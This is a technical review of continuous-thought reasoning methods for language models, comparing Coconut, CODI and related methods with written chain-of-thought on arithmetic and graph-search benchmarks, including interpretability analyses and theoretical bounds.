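A model has to work through an arithmetic word problem in order, because each result goes into the next calculation and one wrong number makes the final answer wrong. GPT-2 trained with Coconut seems to calculate step by step, and researchers can often read the intermediate results from its vectors, but it still solves fewer problems than a model that writes the numbers down. The way Coconut trains the vectors probably explains much of this gap for GPT-2. There is less evidence for the other proposed causes.

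### The grass problem in text and in vectors

John's grass problem takes four calculations: 4-2=2, 2/.5=4, 12/4=3 and 100*3=300. Each result is used in the next calculation, so if the model gets 5 months instead of 4 in the second, it arrives at 2.4 cuts and a bill of 240 dollars. Close answers get no credit, so 299 is as wrong as 12. ProsQA tolerates more imprecision, because the model only has to prefer lempus to scrompus, and a slight preference gives the same answer as near certainty.

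A text model writes down 2 as the first result, even if it also assigned 3 a substantial probability. For the second equation, it can look back at the written 2 and divide it by .5. The last equation needs only the 3 it has just written and the 100 from the question. Each equation is therefore a small calculation on numbers already in the text. If the model had written 3 instead of 2 at the first step, the later equations would have built on that mistake in the same way.

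Coconut has six vectors for the whole problem, and the fourth equation doesn't add any. The model has to keep the 2, the 4 and the 3 in hidden states, and do the final multiplication within the same six thoughts or while it writes its answer. Later positions can attend to earlier thoughts, so the model can still access the 4, but it is stored in a list of 768 numbers that may mix it with other candidates. The text model also gets about three times as many passes through the network.

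### What the vectors hold

Hao and colleagues decoded one thought from one word problem and found likely intermediate results in it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked whether this holds on more than 1,000 test problems. They applied the vocabulary readout to each thought, kept the ten most likely tokens, and used a program to search them for the expected solution. The program works backwards from the final answer, checking that each equation's operands appear at earlier positions than its result. It ignores plus and minus signs, which rarely appear in the decoded vectors.

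In one of these problems, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku. She solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus, so the written solution is 10×3=30, 5×8=40 and 30+40=70. These are the relevant numbers in GPT-2's readout:

| Position | Numbers among the likeliest tokens |
|---|---|
| Thought 1 | 3 and 10 |
| Thought 2 | 30 |
| Thought 3 | none that the solution uses |
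| Thought 4 | 5 and 8 |
| Thought 5 | 40 |
| Thought 6 | 30 |
| Hidden state after thought 6 | 70 |

The model seems to collect two numbers and multiply them, do the same for the second pair, then retrieve the 30 and add. These are the steps of the written solution in nearly the same order.

The program found the original solution for 54% of the problems that GPT-2 solved. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65%. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe also let the program take numbers directly from the question, it found a solution for 93%. This is reasonable because the model can look back at the question and doesn't need to copy the 10 and the 3 into a vector.

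In Coconut on Llama-3.2-1B and both versions of CODI, the other method for training continuous thoughts, the thoughts mostly held results rather than the numbers used to compute them. The program found a solution for 65% to 71% of these models' correct answers when it could use numbers from the question, but for only 8% to 17% when it couldn't.

A list of ten tokens per thought could contain a solution by luck, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched for solutions to other problems of the same length. Even with five attempts per problem, they found one only 2% to 8% of the time. When the models answered incorrectly, the right solution still appeared in 24% to 36% of cases, so its presence is associated with a correct answer but doesn't guarantee one.

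The intermediate results become harder to find as the problems get longer. Among GPT-2's correct answers, the program found a full solution for 99% of two-step problems but only 38% of five-step ones. This drop is too large to be explained by longer solutions giving the search more chances to miss something. If the program missed each step independently and at the same rate, 99% at two steps would imply about 97.5% at five.

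The model probably skipped some of these missing steps. In one problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer, and Rani has 10 more than Monic. The written solution adds Bo's 40 and Monic's 36 to get 76, then adds Rani's 46. GPT-2's thoughts contain 36 and 46 but not 76, yet its answer of 122 is correct, so it apparently added all three numbers at once. The readout is also less reliable for percentages and for numbers that take several tokens, so the search underestimates how often the model uses recognisable steps.

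Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe two other studies of CODI that agree with this. Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in the blog post *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, found the first two intermediate results of three-step word problems in the third and fifth thoughts. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used an artificial task in which a model repeats a calculation on small integers. CODI's thoughts held the intermediate values when the chain had one or two steps, but lacked the middle values when it was longer. The model did the final step while producing the answer, not in its thoughts. That is also the most obvious point for Coconut to do John's last multiplication.

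### Whether the model uses these numbers

A model doesn't necessarily use every number that researchers can read from its vectors. Aswal and colleagues looked for intermediate results in several GPT-2 models and found them more often in the pause-token control than in CODI. Yet the control, which doesn't feed vectors back into the model, scored only 26.4% on GSM8K, compared with 41.8% for CODI. In every model, the order of the thoughts also matched the order of the equations much less closely at later positions.

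Cywiński and colleagues found stronger evidence by using activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of a model into another and measures the effect on the output. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, the experiment confirmed that CODI needs the intermediate results stored in its thoughts.

In Aswal and colleagues' test of restoring internal states, restoring Coconut's thoughts had no effect on ProsQA. On arithmetic, restoring a single thought did little, but restoring all six recovered the original output better than restoring the question did.

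Dilgren and Wiegreffe instead picked a calculation that a thought might contain, such as 22-5=17, changed one of the numbers in the problem, and checked whether the top number in the thought changed to the new result. They tried this three times for each step, on 460 problems whose numbers were all different and each fit in one token. When GPT-2 answered correctly, they could confirm a whole solution in 93% of cases if they required one successful try per step, and in 67% if they required all three. The confirmation rate for wrong answers was up to 62 percentage points lower.

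The drop from 93% to 67% suggests that the calculations are somewhat fragile. A thought in GPT-2 can contain the right number for one version of a problem and the wrong number after a small change. The model might have miscalculated or switched to a different way of solving the problem that the test doesn't recognise. Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that the solutions they recover cause the answers, and they note that the readable steps may result from training on written solutions.

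For Coconut, researchers could confirm far fewer solutions on Llama-3.2-1B than on GPT-2, with a gap of up to 49 points. This fits the earlier finding that Llama gains little from its continuous thoughts on arithmetic.

### The right answer is often there but loses

One of GPT-2's mistakes shows that correct intermediate numbers aren't enough to produce a correct answer. Bailey gets 5 dollars a week for 8 weeks and ends up with 100 dollars. How much did she have at the start? The thoughts contain 5 and 8, then 40, then 100, all correct. But the next thought has 140 at the top, because the model added where it should have subtracted. At the answer position, the correct 60 is only the sixth most likely token.

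This happens fairly often. In 369 of the 793 problems that GPT-2 got wrong, the correct answer was among its ten likeliest tokens.

Cui and colleagues measured the same thing by sampling. They wanted GPT-2 to run some continuous thoughts and then write the remaining equations. When they stopped the continuous thoughts early in a model trained with standard Coconut, it often skipped the equations and gave an answer, probably because the later stages of training had overwritten what it learned in the earlier ones. They therefore retrained the model with examples from earlier stages mixed into the later ones.

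For each GSM8K problem, they ran between one and five thoughts and sampled 100 continuations. Sampling means drawing each token at random according to its probability, so the continuations can differ. For comparison, a text model wrote its first one to five steps without any randomness and then sampled the rest. In each cell below, Coconut comes first and written reasoning second:

| Thoughts or written steps before sampling | Different final answers per problem | Right answer among the 100 (%) | Most common answer is right (%) |
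|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.4 / 9.3 | 82.34 / 62.17 | 44.20 / 44.12 |
| 2 | 25.5 / 6.6 | 78.62 / 55.34 | 41.70 / 44.05 |
| 3 | 21.8 / 4.2 | 75.74 / 48.30 | 39.95 / 42.71 |
| 4 | 17.7 / 2.4 | 70.36 / 45.87 | 39.73 / 43.52 |
| 5 | 15.8 / 1.4 | 69.07 / 44.05 | 39.42 / 43.59 |

After one thought, Coconut produced the right answer at least once in 100 attempts for 266 more problems than the text model did. But when Cui and colleagues took the most common of the 100 answers, Coconut led by only one problem out of 1,319. After five thoughts, it was 55 problems behind. So Coconut has more alternatives available on the task where it does worse, but it doesn't choose among them any better. Cui and colleagues suspect that a model this small can't both keep many candidates and identify the right one.

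However, the setup of the first two comparisons favors Coconut. A text model that has already fixed its first steps has fewer ways to vary, and after three steps most of these problems are nearly finished. Cui and colleagues also don't say how many vectors they used for each equation. If they kept the usual two, one thought replaces only half an equation, which leaves Coconut more to sample. And a model that spreads its guesses over 28 answers will sometimes hit the right one by chance. Running the same test on a model trained to answer directly would show how much of the 82% comes from guessing, but they don't report one.

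These issues affect the most-common-answer column less. As thoughts replace written steps, Coconut's score falls by almost five points, while the text model's score hardly changes. For 175 problems, the right answer also disappears from the 100 samples between the first thought and the fifth.

Cui and colleagues argue that a breadth-first search wouldn't produce this shrinking, because it keeps adding the options it reaches. That is strictly true, but a search that discards weak options would narrow, and Hao and colleagues interpreted a similar narrowing on ProsQA as a sign of progress. On GSM8K, however, the narrowing discards some right answers along with the wrong ones.

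The varied samples, like the probabilities on ProsQA, could reflect uncertainty, so they don't prove that a single vector holds several alternatives. Aswal and colleagues looked for two or more intermediate results in the same thought and rarely found them in any of their arithmetic models. But they counted only numbers from the correct solution, so they would miss a thought that held one right number and one wrong one. The two results are compatible if most of the alternatives are wrong, like Bailey's 140.

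### Whether more thoughts help

If six vectors give the model too little room to calculate, using more should improve accuracy. In Hao and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, accuracy rose as the number of vectors per equation increased to two. With three, it dipped and became less stable, probably because adding three vectors at once disrupted training.

The runs in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, where going up to 21 thoughts brought no gain, used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with about 12 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small. Other methods on the same model put those scores in context:

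| Method | Continuous thoughts | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | – | 60.50 |
| Direct answer | – | 34.11 |
| iCoT | – | 34.00 |
| Coconut | 6 | 32.65 |
| Coconut | 9 | 33.48 |
| Coconut | 12 | 31.29 |
| Coconut | 15 | 32.35 |
| Coconut | 21 | 32.65 |

The paper's main text calls this a modest improvement, but the best Coconut score is less than a point above the first. On a test the size of GSM8K, each score would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the differences could all be noise.

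None of the Coconut runs beat the direct-answer model, so the result is less informative about computation than it appears. If Qwen never learned to calculate with six thoughts, we wouldn't expect 15 more to help. The runs also kept three rounds of training and added more vectors in each, up to seven at a time, so the instability that Hao and colleagues saw when adding three at a time could have been worse here.

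Using many thoughts also slows training. In the same paper's timing test, a training pass with ten thoughts took about ten times as long. A fairer test would gradually add thoughts to a model that already benefits from them, but none of these experiments did that.

### Which causes have evidence?

For GPT-2, the best-supported explanation is that continuous thoughts are hard to train. The six vectors don't help at all without the curriculum, and other training methods reach much higher accuracy with the same number. CODI reached 42.2% with six thoughts in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's tests, compared with 41.6% for written reasoning, and Cui and colleagues report 41.06% for their retrained Coconut.

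The CODI result is the more solid of the two. One of Cui and colleagues' tables gives the retrained model's accuracy as 34.09%, the same as standard Coconut, which may be a copying error. Aswal and colleagues also mixed training stages, in a somewhat different way, and their score fell from 35.7% to 30.8%. But if CODI can match written reasoning on GPT-2, neither using vectors nor limiting them to six can explain the whole gap by itself.

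Too few serial steps could still matter on longer problems. The text model can keep adding equations, while Coconut has six thoughts whether a problem takes two steps or eight. Intermediate results become harder to find as solutions get longer, and CODI loses the middle values in Liang and Pan's task. But both GPT-2 and Llama usually settle on an answer before they have used all six thoughts. If a shortage of steps were the main problem, they should use all six. GPT-2 solves only about 42% of the problems even with written steps, so matching that score doesn't show that six vectors would be enough for a stronger model.

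Continuous thoughts may do worse on arithmetic because they lose precision, since a vector, unlike a written digit, can drift slightly off a number. None of these papers measures whether the numbers in the vectors become less exact from one thought to the next. In the readouts for Carmen's problem, 44 appears just below 40, and 74 just below 70, but the model got that problem right, and a text model might also consider 74 before writing 70. In Bailey's problem, every number was correct until the model chose the wrong operation. One example can't show how common that is. Sorting a large sample of Coconut's errors into wrong numbers and wrong operations would help, and the tools that Dilgren and Wiegreffe built could be used for much of the sorting.

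Pretraining on text is the hardest cause to test. It would explain why written reasoning's lead grows on larger models, which have had more pretraining on text, but those models also had shorter Coconut training. On ProsQA, researchers could compare pretrained models with ones trained from random weights because the questions use only a few sentence patterns. Arithmetic word problems cover topics as varied as lawns, crabs and crosswords, so a model without pretraining would have to learn much more English before its continuous thoughts could be compared with written steps.

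## Does another training method change the split?

On GPT-2, a different training method can remove the split between the two tasks. CODI feeds vectors back into the model as Coconut does, but it scores almost the same as written reasoning on both GSM8K and ProsQA, so it has neither Coconut's loss on arithmetic nor its gain on graph search. The split returns on Llama-3.2-1B, where CODI scores higher than written reasoning on ProsQA and about six points lower on GSM8K.

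### Guiding the vectors during training

Coconut's training loss never checks what a continuous thought contains. CODI, SIM-CoT and CoLaR all give the vectors closer guidance.

In *CODI*, Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) dropped the staged curriculum because they suspected that a model forgets what it learned in earlier stages. Their method trains one model on two tasks at once. In the first, the model learns to write out the solution and the answer. In the second, it learns to answer the same question after six continuous thoughts. The words "The answer is:" come before the answer in both tasks, and an additional loss makes the model's hidden states at that colon more alike across the two tasks.

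In John's grass problem, the model can look back at 4-2=2, 2/.5=4 and 12/4=3 when it reaches the colon in the written task. In the continuous task, it has only the question and six vectors. The matching loss measures how far apart the two sets of hidden states are, averaged over the model's $M$ layers:

$$L_{\text{match}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{l=1}^{M} \left| \mathrm{sg}[h^l_{\text{written}}] - h^l_{\text{continuous}} \right|$$

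The sg stands for stop-gradient, so this loss moves the continuous side toward the written side, not the reverse. The total loss is a weighted sum of this term and the ordinary losses for the two tasks.

The written solution leaves out its last equation, here 100*3=300. Otherwise the model could copy 300 from it, and the hidden states at the colon would contain little about how to work out the answer. When Shen and colleagues kept the last equation, GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 31.7%. Removing the matching loss instead lowered accuracy to 24.5%, so learning to write solutions helps the continuous task only a little unless training also connects the two.

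Shen and colleagues argue that matching a single position is enough because written steps mostly add something to the hidden state at the colon:

$$h_{\text{with steps}} \approx h_{\text{without steps}} + \text{shift}$$

The continuous thoughts then only have to produce the same shift. But the derivation leaves the softmax out of the attention formula. With the softmax, more attention to one token means less for the others, so the tokens' effects don't simply add up. The fall to 24.5% is better evidence that the matching works.

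CODI still doesn't determine which thought should hold which step. *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a second language model, a decoder, used only during training. The decoder gets one continuous thought, without the question, and has to write the matching step. In John's problem, the first thought must therefore contain enough information for the decoder to write 4-2=2, and the second enough for 2/.5=4. The decoder's errors provide a training signal for each thought. Researchers can add the decoder's loss to either Coconut or CODI, and they discard the decoder before testing, so it doesn't slow the model down.

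Wei and colleagues designed the decoder after finding that Coconut's training could collapse when they added more thoughts. In one failed run with five thoughts, accuracy dropped to 12.5%. The vectors had become nearly identical and decoded mostly to numbers, with almost no plus or minus signs. With the decoder, Coconut's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 36.6% to 44.8% on GPT-2, while CODI's rose only from 42.0% to 42.6%. Coconut's 2.1-point lead over written reasoning, which scored 42.7%, is about 28 of the 1,319 problems and could be luck, but its 8.2-point improvement with the decoder is much less likely to be.

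CoLaR, from Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think Silently, Think Fast*, doesn't feed back the model's own hidden states. It cuts the written solution into groups of $c$ tokens and merges each group's embeddings into one vector:

$$z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}} \sum_{j=1}^{c} e(x_j)$$

A small extra network learns to predict the next merged vector, and the model also learns to predict a randomly chosen token from each group. The formula is close to an average, but dividing by $c$ would make the values smaller than those of ordinary embeddings. With $c = 2$, a plain average lowered Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 40.1% to 36.9%. All the merged vectors are known in advance, so training on a whole solution takes one pass, whereas Coconut needs a separate pass for each thought.

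### Scores on both tasks

Shen et al., Wei et al. and Tan et al. report no ProsQA scores in their main experiments, but Cui et al. compared all the methods on both tasks. In Cui et al.'s table, SIM-CoT is CODI with the added decoder, and CoLaR merges five tokens at a time.

| Method | GPT-2, GSM8K (%) | GPT-2, ProsQA (%) | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K (%) | Llama-3.2-1B, ProsQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
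| Written reasoning | 43.56 | 81.00 | 61.74 | 90.60 |
| Coconut | 34.09 | 97.80 | 36.97 | 99.40 |
| CODI | 43.59 | 80.80 | 55.57 | 100.00 |
| SIM-CoT | 42.23 | 80.60 | 56.03 | 100.00 |
| CoLaR | 18.44 | 77.52 | 25.23 | 98.20 |

On GPT-2, CODI scores within 0.2 points of written reasoning on each task. Coconut and CODI both use six continuous thoughts and feed each one back into the model, so this feedback alone can't explain Coconut's result on either task.

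The ProsQA result fits Hao and colleagues' controls, in which the staged curriculum raised GPT-2 to 95.5% without any vectors. CODI keeps the vectors but drops the curriculum, and most of the gain disappears. Adding the decoder to CODI doesn't bring it back. A ProsQA result for Coconut with the decoder would be useful because that combination keeps the curriculum, but Cui and colleagues report only the CODI version.

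Dilgren and Wiegreffe got a similar CODI score of 81.6% on ProsQA with GPT-2. But their written-reasoning model scored only 74.2%, so CODI led by 7.4 points in their experiments. Whether CODI beats written reasoning here therefore depends on which baseline we trust. CODI still scored 16.4 points below Coconut in the same experiments. Some of that gap could come from the amount of training. Cui and colleagues found a similar gap, and they trained Coconut on ProsQA for 50 epochs and CODI for 20.

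CoLaR's low arithmetic scores are due in large part to heavy compression. In Tan and colleagues' own tests on Llama-3.2-1B, it scored 26.8% when it merged five tokens at a time and 40.1% when it merged two, compared with 49.4% for written reasoning. Cui and colleagues chose five to keep the number of vectors close to the six the other methods use.

### What the larger model changes

On Llama-3.2-1B, every continuous method in the table beats written reasoning on ProsQA and trails it on GSM8K. So CODI's results on GPT-2 don't show that a better training method removes the split in general.

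CODI narrows the arithmetic gap considerably. In Cui and colleagues' results, it trails written reasoning by 6.2 points, while Coconut trails by 24.8. Other teams also found that CODI narrows the gap, but they differ on how much. CODI trailed by 3.4 points in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's runs, by 6.0 in Shen and colleagues', and by an average of 8.9 over five runs in Yerram, He and Choi's *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (2026).

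The perfect score on ProsQA is weaker evidence for continuous thoughts than it seems, because the noise tests showed that Llama's CODI model barely relies on its vectors there. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained a three-mode Llama with CODI instead of Coconut. On ProsQA, its CODI answers were 0.4 points less accurate than its direct answers and 1.6 points more accurate than its answers with written reasoning.

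CoLaR is an exception, because its accuracy on ProsQA falls to about chance without its vectors. With them, it beat written reasoning by 7.6 points on Llama. But Dilgren and Wiegreffe's text model scored 95.2% on the same test, which would cut that lead to three points.

The three-mode training also shows that CODI's success at arithmetic is fragile. On GSM8K with Llama, CODI trailed written reasoning by 3.4 points in separate training but by 19.9 in three-mode training, where it also trailed direct answers by 2.4. On GPT-2, CODI was still 5.9 points ahead of direct answers and 3.5 behind written reasoning, whereas Coconut lost its lead over direct answers.

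### Repairing Coconut's curriculum

The retrained Coconut that Cui and colleagues used for their sampling test keeps the curriculum but changes which examples the model sees at each stage. Standard Coconut drops a stage's examples when that stage ends. The retrained version mixes examples from every stage $i$ from 0 to $k$ during stage $k$, in proportion to $i + 1$. At stage 3, 10% of the examples come from stage 0, where all the steps are written out, 20% from stage 1, 30% from stage 2 and 40% from stage 3. This mix continues to train the model on the link between its thoughts and the steps that follow them.

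This raised GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K from 34.09% to 41.06%, which is 2.5 points below written reasoning. It also raised accuracy from 24.90% to 33.48% on the version whose training solutions use natural language instead of bare equations. The repaired Coconut therefore comes close to the results Shen and colleagues report on that version, which are 34.8% for written reasoning and 35.3% for CODI.

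The improvement needs confirming because the same paper gives a conflicting figure elsewhere, and Aswal and colleagues saw a drop when they mixed stages differently. The improvement was also smaller on Llama-3.2-1B, where the repaired model scored 39.68%, 2.7 points above standard Coconut and 22 points below reasoning in text.

On ProsQA, mixing the stages made almost no difference to accuracy. Cui and colleagues then tried to stop the model from learning to jump straight from the question to the answer. In the early stages, they trained it only on the step immediately after its thoughts. For Tom's question, one thought replaces the step from Tom to terpus. Standard Coconut then trains on the steps to brimpus and lempus and on the answer, while the changed version trains only on the step to brimpus.

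| GPT-2 on ProsQA | Clean (%) | With noise in the vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Coconut | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| Mixed stages | 97.4 | 94.8 |
| Next step only | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Both changes | 93.6 | 4.4 |

The noisy score for standard Coconut is 89.0% in the paper's main table, and Cui and colleagues don't explain the difference. With either score, only the model with both changes depends heavily on its vectors. That model is 4.2 points less accurate than standard Coconut but 12.6 points more accurate than written reasoning.

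This result is better evidence for continuous thoughts on ProsQA than the original 97%, because GPT-2 scores higher here with the vectors than with text and seems to depend on them. It doesn't show that the vectors carry out a search. The 4.4% score is so low that the noise probably also kept the model from giving a usable answer. A pause-token control with the same two changes would show how much the feedback adds.

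Training on the next step alone also resembles the objective that Zhu and colleagues used for their two-layer models, whose thoughts held several categories. Decoding the thoughts of this repaired GPT-2 would therefore be a good test of whether the objective, and not just the small size of their models, produces superposition.

### Thinking while reading the question

In February 2026, Google researchers and academic colleagues published *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*. Their method, Thinking States, lets a model start reasoning before the question ends. The model reads its input in chunks of several tokens. After each chunk, a small added network can write a short thought in ordinary text. Another network compresses this thought into a fixed-size block of vectors, which the model adds to the embeddings of the next chunk. If a problem begins with a bakery making "10 dozen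 doughnuts every day", the model writes 10*12=120 as soon as it has read that phrase, and carries the result forward as it reads the price.

The text thoughts make training easier. A stronger model or a program marks where in each question a step becomes possible, so the right thought for every chunk is known in advance. Training can then process the whole question in parallel, without sending gradients back through one thought after another. The thoughts are also readable, unlike Coconut's.

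On grade-school arithmetic, Thinking States scored 42.22% with Qwen2.5-1.5B, eight to ten points above direct answers and Coconut on the same model but 18 points below written reasoning. Word problems usually state the question only at the end, and by then the model may have calculated the wrong quantity. Repeating the question at the start of the problems the model had got wrong raised overall accuracy to 48.65%. This change could only raise the score, because the problems it had got right were left unchanged.

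The same model did much better on questions that combine two facts. It matched written reasoning both when the facts came from fine-tuning (54.91% versus 54.79%) and when they came from the base model's own knowledge (43.05% versus 43.07%). Coconut scored 33.71% and 32.60%, respectively.

The largest gains came from keeping track of something that changes repeatedly. In the parity task, a coin starts as heads or tails and people flip it in turn. In the variable task, the model follows several numbers as they change. The team trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on sequences up to a certain length and tested it on sequences of up to 100 operations:

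| Task | Longest training sequence | Direct answer (%) | Written reasoning (%) | Thinking States (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 10 | 54.67 | 12.35 | 98.37 |
| Parity | 40 | 59.60 | 64.38 | 100.00 |
| Variables | 10 | 2.15 | 6.78 | 33.76 |
| Variables | 40 | 2.19 | 87.75 | 97.71 |

All the models were perfect at the lengths they had trained on, so these figures measure how well they handle longer sequences. The text model has to write a longer chain than any it wrote in training, while Thinking States spreads its updates over the input as it reads. The text model's 12.35% on parity is far worse than guessing, which suggests that its chains broke down before they reached a usable answer. The team didn't test on ProsQA, so we can't tell from these results whether Thinking States would also beat text at graph search.

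### Larger models and harder mathematics

Some continuous methods beat written reasoning on hard mathematics when both get the same kind of training, but their vectors differ from Coconut's. Methods that feed back raw hidden states, as Coconut does, still perform worse than written reasoning.

Wei and colleagues tested CODI with their decoder on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues scaled CoLaR to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and also used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and training strengthens the ones that reach the right answer. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to another kind of vector, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised for mathematics. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports scores on the separate tests, which include the AIME, a difficult competition for school students, and GPQA,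 a set of science questions.

| Method | Model | Test | Continuous (%) | Written (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI with decoder | Llama 3.2-3B | GSM8K | 62.3 | 71.5 |
| CODI with decoder | Llama 3.1-8B | GSM8K | 64.1 | 71.7 |
| CoLaR | Llama, 8B | GSM8K | 71.9 | 76.5 |
| CoLaR | Llama, 8B | MATH-500 | 52.4 | 54.6 |
| CoLaR | Llama, 8B | GPQA | 37.5 | 35.7 |
| Latent-GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 80.40 | 75.15 |
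| Latent-GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 26.56 | 16.61 |
| Latent-GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2025 | 23.23 | 19.79 |
| Latent-GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 36.68 | 38.25 |

The decoder reduced CODI's deficit on the 8-billion-parameter model from 10.6 points to 7.6. CoLaR comes closer to matching text reasoning, but the comparison is uneven because CoLaR was trained with reinforcement learning and the text model wasn't. CoLaR's small lead on GPQA could disappear if the text model had the same training.

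Latent-GRPO makes a fairer comparison, since both models had reinforcement learning. Its vectors are weighted mixtures of the embeddings of the $K$ likeliest next tokens:

$$s_t = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_{t,i}\, e_{t,i}$$

If one word has a probability of 40% and another 35%, both contribute to the next input. The vector stays close to the word embeddings that the model was already trained to process. After supervised training alone, this method trailed text by about three points on average over the four tests. After reinforcement learning, it led by 4.27 points, with chains less than a third as long.

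The written-reasoning baseline that Latent-GRPO beat was far from the limit of written reasoning, so beating it doesn't make Latent-GRPO better than the best text models. The baseline solved 19.79% of AIME 2025, while *LaTER* (2026) reports 70.0% for Qwen3-14B reasoning in text. Qwen3-14B is twice as large as the baseline model and was trained differently, so the gap between the two scores isn't evidence about the vectors themselves.

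Latent-GRPO's success isn't clear support for superposition either, even though every vector is a mixture of likely words. Latent-GRPO warns that strengthening several correct solutions at once can push the first vector toward an average that leads to none of them, so it uses only one correct solution to update that vector. The method seems to benefit from mixing likely words, although mixing whole solution paths can be harmful.

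CODI falls well behind written reasoning when the training solutions are long. Yerram and colleagues compared CODI and their own method, which averages token embeddings, with written reasoning on solutions of different lengths. Both methods stayed competitive when the training solutions were equations of about 25 tokens or short explanations of about 62. On harder problems from the MATH test, with solutions of about 350 tokens written by a language model, both reached only about 35% of the text model's accuracy. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better, but the GPT-2 result, where CODI matches written reasoning, depends on training solutions that are already very short.

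Another design has nearly closed the gap on grade-school arithmetic. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) uses a model that passes its internal states through the same layers several times. At sizes up to 3 billion parameters, the model scored within 1.5 points of written reasoning on GSM8K. In an experiment with natural-language solutions, it scored 68.13%, compared with 68.41% for written reasoning and 55.9% for CODI, and took about a seventh as long to reason as the written version.

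Several methods from 2026 reason partly in vectors and partly in text. LaTER lets Qwen3-14B explore in vectors before it writes out and checks a solution. Its score on AIME 2025 rose from 70.0% to 73.3% without extra training and to 80.0% with it. The test has 30 problems, so these gains are equivalent to one and three more correct answers. Selective Latent Thinking switches between vectors and text, keeping in text the steps that need exact numbers. This raised Latent-GRPO's average over the four tests from 41.72% to 43.38%. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) keeps about 20% of the tokens in each step as text and compresses the rest.

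## Is the divide between exploring and calculating?

It doesn't seem to be generally true that continuous thoughts are good for exploring and bad for calculating. On an arithmetic puzzle that also requires a search, small models trained from scratch scored higher with continuous thoughts than with written-out steps. The pattern of scoring higher than written-out steps on ProsQA and lower on GSM8K is clearest in GPT-2 fine-tuned with Coconut, and that model seems to do little exploring in its vectors.

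### How commitment could cause a trade-off

Zou, Xiong and Liu, in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, take Coconut's scores of 97.0% on ProsQA and 34.1% on GSM8K as a puzzle and try to explain both with one quantity. Their Symbolic Index is the probability that the model gives to its likeliest next token:

$$I_S = \max_u \, p(u \mid h, x)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state and $x$ is the question. An index near 1 means the model has nearly settled on one option. With four options, an index of 0.25 means it favors none of them.

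A high index protects a calculation. The runner-up can't have a probability above $1 - I_S$, so the gap $\Delta$ between the top two scores (before the softmax) has a minimum size:

$$\Delta \ge \log \frac{I_S}{1 - I_S}$$

The gap is at least 4.6 at an index of 0.99, but could be as small as 0.4 at an index of 0.6. In John's grass problem, a text model that gives the first result, 2, a probability of 0.99 will still write 2 after a sizeable disturbance to its scores. The next step then receives the ordinary embedding of 2, unaffected by the disturbance. Zou and colleagues call this a reset, and prove that disturbances too small to change any chosen token never change the chain.

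Continuous thoughts have no reset. Suppose each thought adds a random error with variance $\sigma^2$ to each of its $d$ numbers, and one step can stretch an existing error by a factor of at most $L$. After $M$ thoughts, the expected squared error is at most

$$\frac{1 - L^{2M}}{1 - L^2} \, d\sigma^2$$

or $M d\sigma^2$ if $L$ is exactly 1. Over six thoughts, the error can then grow to six times that of a single thought. If $L$ is 1.1, it can grow to about ten times.

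But commitment makes it harder to keep several branches open. To measure this, Zou and colleagues compare the model's probabilities $p$ with an even spread $q$ over $B$ valid options. They use the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The paper's main text prints a different formula, but its appendix proves this one:

$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \ge -\log B - \frac{1}{B}\left[\log I_S + (B-1)\log\frac{1 - I_S}{B-1}\right]$$

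Alex had four possible first steps, so $B = 4$. The minimum distance from an even spread is 0 at an index of 0.25, about 0.25 at 0.6, and 2.9 at 0.99. On this account, committing at every step makes written reasoning reliable at calculating but bad at exploring, while Coconut explores well and calculates unreliably because it doesn't commit at every step.

### Gaps between the theorems and the scores

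The theorems are weaker than this explanation needs. A high index guarantees a large gap between the top two scores, but the gap can also be large when the index is low. For example, if the leading token has a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6 is spread evenly over 60 tokens, the leader is 40 times as likely as any other token, which is a gap of 3.7. Below an index of 0.5, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

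The error formula has a similar problem. The theorem gives it as the exact error, but the proof only shows that it is an upper bound. The formula also treats each thought as a function of the previous thought alone. Coconut can attend to the question and all its earlier thoughts, so it has some chance to correct a number that has drifted.

The reset helps text only with small errors that arise after the last layer. If the model writes 3 instead of 2, the full error carries into the next equation. In Bailey's problem, Coconut added instead of subtracting, which isn't the kind of gradual drift the theorem describes either.

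On exploration, Zou and colleagues prove that Coconut never gives any option a probability above $1 - \delta$, for some positive $\delta$. This guarantee is very weak, because $\delta$ could be tiny. A text model's probabilities also stay below 1, since a softmax over finite scores never gives any token a probability of exactly 1. The contrast between Coconut and text models comes mainly from the assumption that a text model concentrates its probability ever more sharply. The proof also leaves out the last stage of the curriculum, when no written steps remain, which is the stage researchers test on ProsQA.

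Zou and colleagues also claim to prove that continuous thoughts need a curriculum. For the proof, they construct an example with three possible hidden states in which all the training data follow a shortcut. This shows only that training without a curriculum can fail, and CODI does well on arithmetic without one.

### Measuring commitment and adding noise

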